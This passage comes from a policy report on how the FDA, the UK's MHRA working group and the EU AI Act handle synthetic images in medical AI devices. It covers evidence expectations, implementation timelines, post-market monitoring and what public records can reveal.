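These recommendations include much of the with-and-without comparison described earlier, but not the model trained without synthetic images. A model could therefore pass even if the synthetic images had made it worse. For example, if the company's target is a sensitivity of 85%, a model trained with synthetic images would meet it at 87%, even if training on real images alone would have given 90%. This is defensible for a regulator, who has to judge whether the device is safe and effective, not whether the company could have built a better one. But it leaves the developer to find out whether the synthetic images helped.

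The FDA does not expect studies to be statistically powered for each patient group unless the company makes a specific claim about that group. It asks only for reasonable numbers of patients, so a substantial drop in performance in a small group could go unnoticed.

The draft does not rule out synthetic test data. The FDA lists simulated data and phantoms alongside clinical data for studies of whether a device gives consistent results. This is a fairly safe use, because a device that gives two different answers for the same simulated scan is inconsistent however realistic the scan is. Simulated data is less safe for estimating how many real cancers a device will find, because the estimate depends on how well the simulated cancers match real ones.

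### Simulations have their own guidance

In November 2023 the FDA issued final guidance on the credibility of computer modeling and simulation in device applications. It applies to models built from physics or biological mechanisms, but not to those learned purely from data. A simulated CT scan of a digital phantom could therefore fall within its scope, but an image from a diffusion model would not.

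The guidance builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. A company first states the question the simulation will help answer. It then assesses how much the decision depends on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be, and gathers evidence in proportion to both.

Under this approach, the same simulated scans can need very different amounts of evidence depending on how they are used. If a company uses simulated head CTs only for training and then tests the model on 1,000 real patients, the decision to authorize the device depends mostly on the results from those patients. If the simulated scans are the only test of whether the model detects a rare type of bleeding, the company would need strong evidence that the simulated scanner and bleeding both behave like real ones, because the decision depends almost entirely on those scans.

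Sizikova gave a technical reason for treating the two kinds of synthetic image differently. A scan captures only part of the information about the body, and a generator that learns from scans cannot recover the rest, so it may produce impossible anatomy. A simulation starts from a model of the body itself, but it is often slower to build and run, and its images may look unrealistic.

FDA researchers are developing simulated CT scans of children with bleeding in the brain, which they intend to use to assess devices. Sizikova explained that how well most AI devices perform in children is unknown, and that simulation avoids exposing children to radiation to collect test data. This is a research project, and a company could not assume that the FDA would accept such scans in place of scans from real patients.

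### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on August 18, 2026, and invited comments until October 19. The discussion paper covers risk assessment, evaluation before a device goes on sale and monitoring afterward. The agency states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence companies should submit.

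The paper discussed in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) concerns devices that use generative AI themselves. Its definition, as quoted there, covers models that generate "derived synthetic content" such as text and images. A chatbot that advises patients would qualify. A pneumonia classifier trained largely on AI-generated X-rays appears to fall outside the definition because it produces only a risk score.

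According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper would allow synthetic data to supplement real patient data in retrospective evaluations when real data are scarce. The FDA also suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer of a large general-purpose model could describe the provenance of its training data. Companies that build devices on that model could refer to the file in their own applications.

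Neither idea is a standard for synthetic training images. Summaries of the discussion paper by Innolitics, Lenz (*Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026) and Covington (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026) mention no such standard elsewhere in it, although they may have left one out.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could maintain evaluation data sets. This could help developers who use synthetic images. For example, a hospital with too few positive scans to tell whether synthetic images improved its model could test the model on a larger shared collection. The collection would have to stay private so that nobody could train a model or a generator on it.

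Covington expects any formal policy to take months or years, and points out that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but issued key guidance only several years later.

### The UK working group's report

The most detailed regulatory discussion of synthetic data comes from the United Kingdom. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device (AIaMDs)* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) presents the views of an expert group convened by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank. Reich, Mitchell and colleagues state that the report is not official MHRA guidance. It excludes images and mainly concerns tables of patient data, such as ages, test results and diagnoses, but they say some of its principles may inform future guidance on images.

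The group bases its advice on three principles:

- Fidelity means that the synthetic data reproduce the statistical patterns and clinical relationships in real data.
- Representativeness means that they reflect the full range of patients for whom the device is intended.
- Transparency means that the company explains how it made the data, what it assumed and why it used them.

Fidelity is the hardest of these principles to apply to images. Reich and colleagues advise companies to prioritise fidelity over privacy measures that alter the data during generation, and to protect privacy by restricting access instead. This may suit tabular data such as blood pressures, but an image generator can achieve high fidelity by copying its training scans, so applying the principle to images would require a separate check for copying.

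The group also describes four levels of reliance on synthetic data:

| Level | How the company uses synthetic data |
|---|---|
| 1 | To supplement a real data set that is already large |
| 2 | With expert knowledge or mechanistic models, to make up for gaps in real data |
| 3 | To generate more data by interpolation or "boosting" where real data are limited |
| 4 | As the main evidence, without additional real data or expert adjustment |

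Reich and colleagues offer the levels as a question for companies to consider and set no pass mark for any of them. They generally advise relying less on synthetic data for riskier devices, and say that regulatory evidence should rarely consist of synthetic data alone.

The levels are a poor guide to the proction of synthetic images in the training set. Moroianu and colleagues added up to 565,000 synthetic X-rays to about 66,000 real ones. This looks like level 1, since 66,000 is a large real data set, yet almost 90% of the images were synthetic. Another developer might add 50 synthetic scans to 150 real ones and be at level 3 with a synthetic share of only 25%. The scale may still be a reasonable measure of risk, because Moroianu and colleagues had many more real patients with which to detect a problem.

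Several of the group's questions would apply directly to images. The group asks how the method of generating data differs from the diagnostic model it supports, whether the generator could amplify bias in its source data, whether synthetic data could leak between training and testing, and what protects the device from model collapse. For boosted data, the group also asks whether the company has checked them against real data and had human experts review them.

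Reich and colleagues are more open to synthetic test data than the evidence on images supports. They call testing on unseen real data the gold standard, but add that regulators may accept synthetic test sets if the company can justify them. Synthetic test images may reveal that a model fails on an unusual case, but passing such a test is weak evidence that the model will work on real patients, as Peng and colleagues' pneumonia model showed.

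### The EU AI Act and the device regulations

Of the binding rules discussed here, only the European Union's deal specifically with AI training data. For "high-risk" systems, Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also manage the data's origin, preparation and labeling, examine the data for bias, and identify gaps.

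These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by August 2, 2027. Lawmakers attributed the change to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act would cover synthetic images as part of a training set, but it gives no method or threshold for judging them. If 1% of a developer's synthetic mammograms show deformed breasts, the Act does not specify whether the set is free enough of errors. The requirement that data be representative is also open to interpretation. If a developer uses synthetic images to raise cases of a rare disease from 1% to 50% of the training set, the set becomes less like the patient population but perhaps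 better for teaching a model to recognize the disease.

The Act mentions synthetic data in its rules on bias. Developers may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias only under strict conditions. One condition, now in Article 4a, is that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective, and the developer must record why. The argument for real data is good, because generated X-rays of Asian patients can't establish how often a model misses disease in real Asian patients. A developer would still have to make that argument for the particular device.

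A separate rule, Article 50, requires providers of generative AI to mark their output as artificial. The European Union gave providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply. These marks can help an archive identify generated scans. But before training, developers would have to remove any mark in the image itself, since a model could learn to use it as a shortcut, and record the image's origin separately.

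Medical AI must also comply with the EU's device regulations. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) answers questions about how these regulations fit with the AI Act, but it is not legally binding. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need approval from a notified body, an independent organization that checks products, count as high-risk under the AI Act. Companies can build the Act's controls into their existing quality systems and technical files, provided they meet both sets of requirements in full.

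Some of the overlap may disappear before 2028. The July 2026 amendment allows the European Commission to limit Article 10 and other duties where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the proposal would make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI.

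If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a model before August 2, 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, including Article 10, until it significantly changes the design. A device trained largely on synthetic images and launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without complying with Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed.

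### International principles

In 2021, the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published ten principles of good machine learning practice. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national regulators work on common approaches, has since issued its own version. Reich and colleagues list it among the resources that companies should consult. The principles are not binding, and none of the original ten deals specifically with synthetic data.

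The regulatory documents call for data that represent the intended patients, independent training and test sets, sound reference standards, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after release. To check independence, a company that uses synthetic images needs to compare the test set with both the generator's source data and the diagnostic model's training set.

### Monitoring after a device goes on sale

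US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA. A device's route to market affects whether they also need a plan for monitoring its performance. The FDA generally does not require a plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The agency may require monitoring of a new type of device and later ones like it. For devices that need full premarket approval, it may make a plan a condition of approval.

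UK law requires manufacturers to carry out post-market surveillance. Reich and colleagues recommend additional measures if a company relied on synthetic data before launch, and encourage companies to collect performance data throughout the five years before recertification. EU device law also requires post-market surveillance. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027.

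Much of this monitoring looks for changes, such as a new mix of patients or a new scanner. A flaw learned from synthetic images is present from the first day, so the device's performance may stay steady. To find the flaw, the company has to compare the device's results in use with the performance it claimed before launch.

That comparison takes many patients. If a company claimed a sensitivity of 90% and the true figure were 85%, it would need confirmed diagnoses for about 250 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level. In a screening program that finds five cancers per 1,000 people, this means following about 50,000 people. The company would also have to find the patients whose cancer the device missed, some of whom may be diagnosed at another hospital.

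In the 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a generative AI device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, argues strongly for this. It says that pre-launch studies test only one version of a device on one group of patients and can cost enough to bankrupt a company. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to adopt them. For devices trained on synthetic images, the trade would be risky unless monitoring included enough confirmed diagnoses to reveal a flaw present from the start.

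In 2024 Innolitics' representative proposed running synthetic test cases through a device every night and checking its outputs automatically. This could work well for detecting software changes, because a changed model may produce different outputs for the same images. But it would not detect a change in the hospital's patients, or show that the device misses a disease absent from the synthetic images.

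### What the public record can and cannot show

The FDA publishes summaries of the evidence for devices it authorizes, as well as recall notices and incident reports. None of the regulatory documents above gives the number of authorized devices trained or tested on synthetic images, or attributes a recall or injury to such images. Researchers could look for this information in the FDA's summaries and reports, but these would be difficult to interpret.

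A company may tell the FDA about synthetic data without telling the public. Under the draft guidance, details of the training data belong in the software section of the application, which is separate from the public summary. The FDA gives an example of a summary with a "model card", a short standard description of an AI model, but the model card is also only a recommendation.

A summary that does not mention synthetic images is weak evidence that the device was trained without them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 authorized devices were trained on synthetic images, and 10% of those devices' summaries mention it. Of the 980 summaries that do not mention synthetic images, 180 would belong to devices that used them, so reading one of these summaries would lower the estimated chance that the device used synthetic images only from 20% to 18%. If disclosure were compulsory and 95% of companies complied,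 the chance would fall to about 1%.

A keyword search would also produce errors. A "synthetic" mammogram can be a flat image calculated from a three-dimensional scan of a real patient, and "augmentation" often means only flipping and cropping real images. A company might also describe generated images as "simulated" or "artificial", or mention only the total number of training images.

Incidents are even harder to trace to synthetic images. Someone has to notice that the device missed a disease, report it, and investigate the training data instead of blaming the scanner or the radiologist. The manufacturer then needs records of which images were synthetic, and probably has to retrain the model without them to see whether the error disappears. Suppose the cause appeared in the public record in only 5% of such cases. Even if synthetic images had caused ten incidents, there would be a 60% chance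 that this cause was missing from the record for all ten.

A summary that mentioned synthetic images would be more informative, but it would show only that the FDA, after considering all the evidence, authorized a device whose developer used them. It would not prove that the images helped.

### Which gates regulators require

In the table below, "open" means that the documents discussed here let the company choose the check. The EU entries for August 2028 could change if the Commission decides that device law already provides enough protection.

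| Gate | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how the synthetic data were made and why they are suitable | Recommended in draft guidance | Recommended by the working group, for tabular data | General duties on data origin and preparation from August 2028 |
| Check each synthetic image for anatomy and label | Open | Open | Open |
| Meet a pass mark for FID, coverage or a similar score | Open | Open | Open |
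| Have experts review the synthetic data | Open | Suggested by the working group for boosted tabular data | Open |
| Limit the share of synthetic images | Open | No limit, but the working group advises less reliance for riskier devices | Open |
| Compare with a model trained on real images only | Open | Open | Open |
| Test on real patients from other hospitals | Recommended in draft guidance, generally with different sites | Real data preferred by the working group, with exceptions | Representative test data required from August 2028, with no explicit rule that they be real |
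| Check results or data for bias between patient groups | Recommended in draft guidance | Recommended by the working group | Examination of data for bias required from August 2028 |
| Monitor the device after sale | Incident reports required; performance monitoring plans required for some devices | Surveillance required | Surveillance required under device law |
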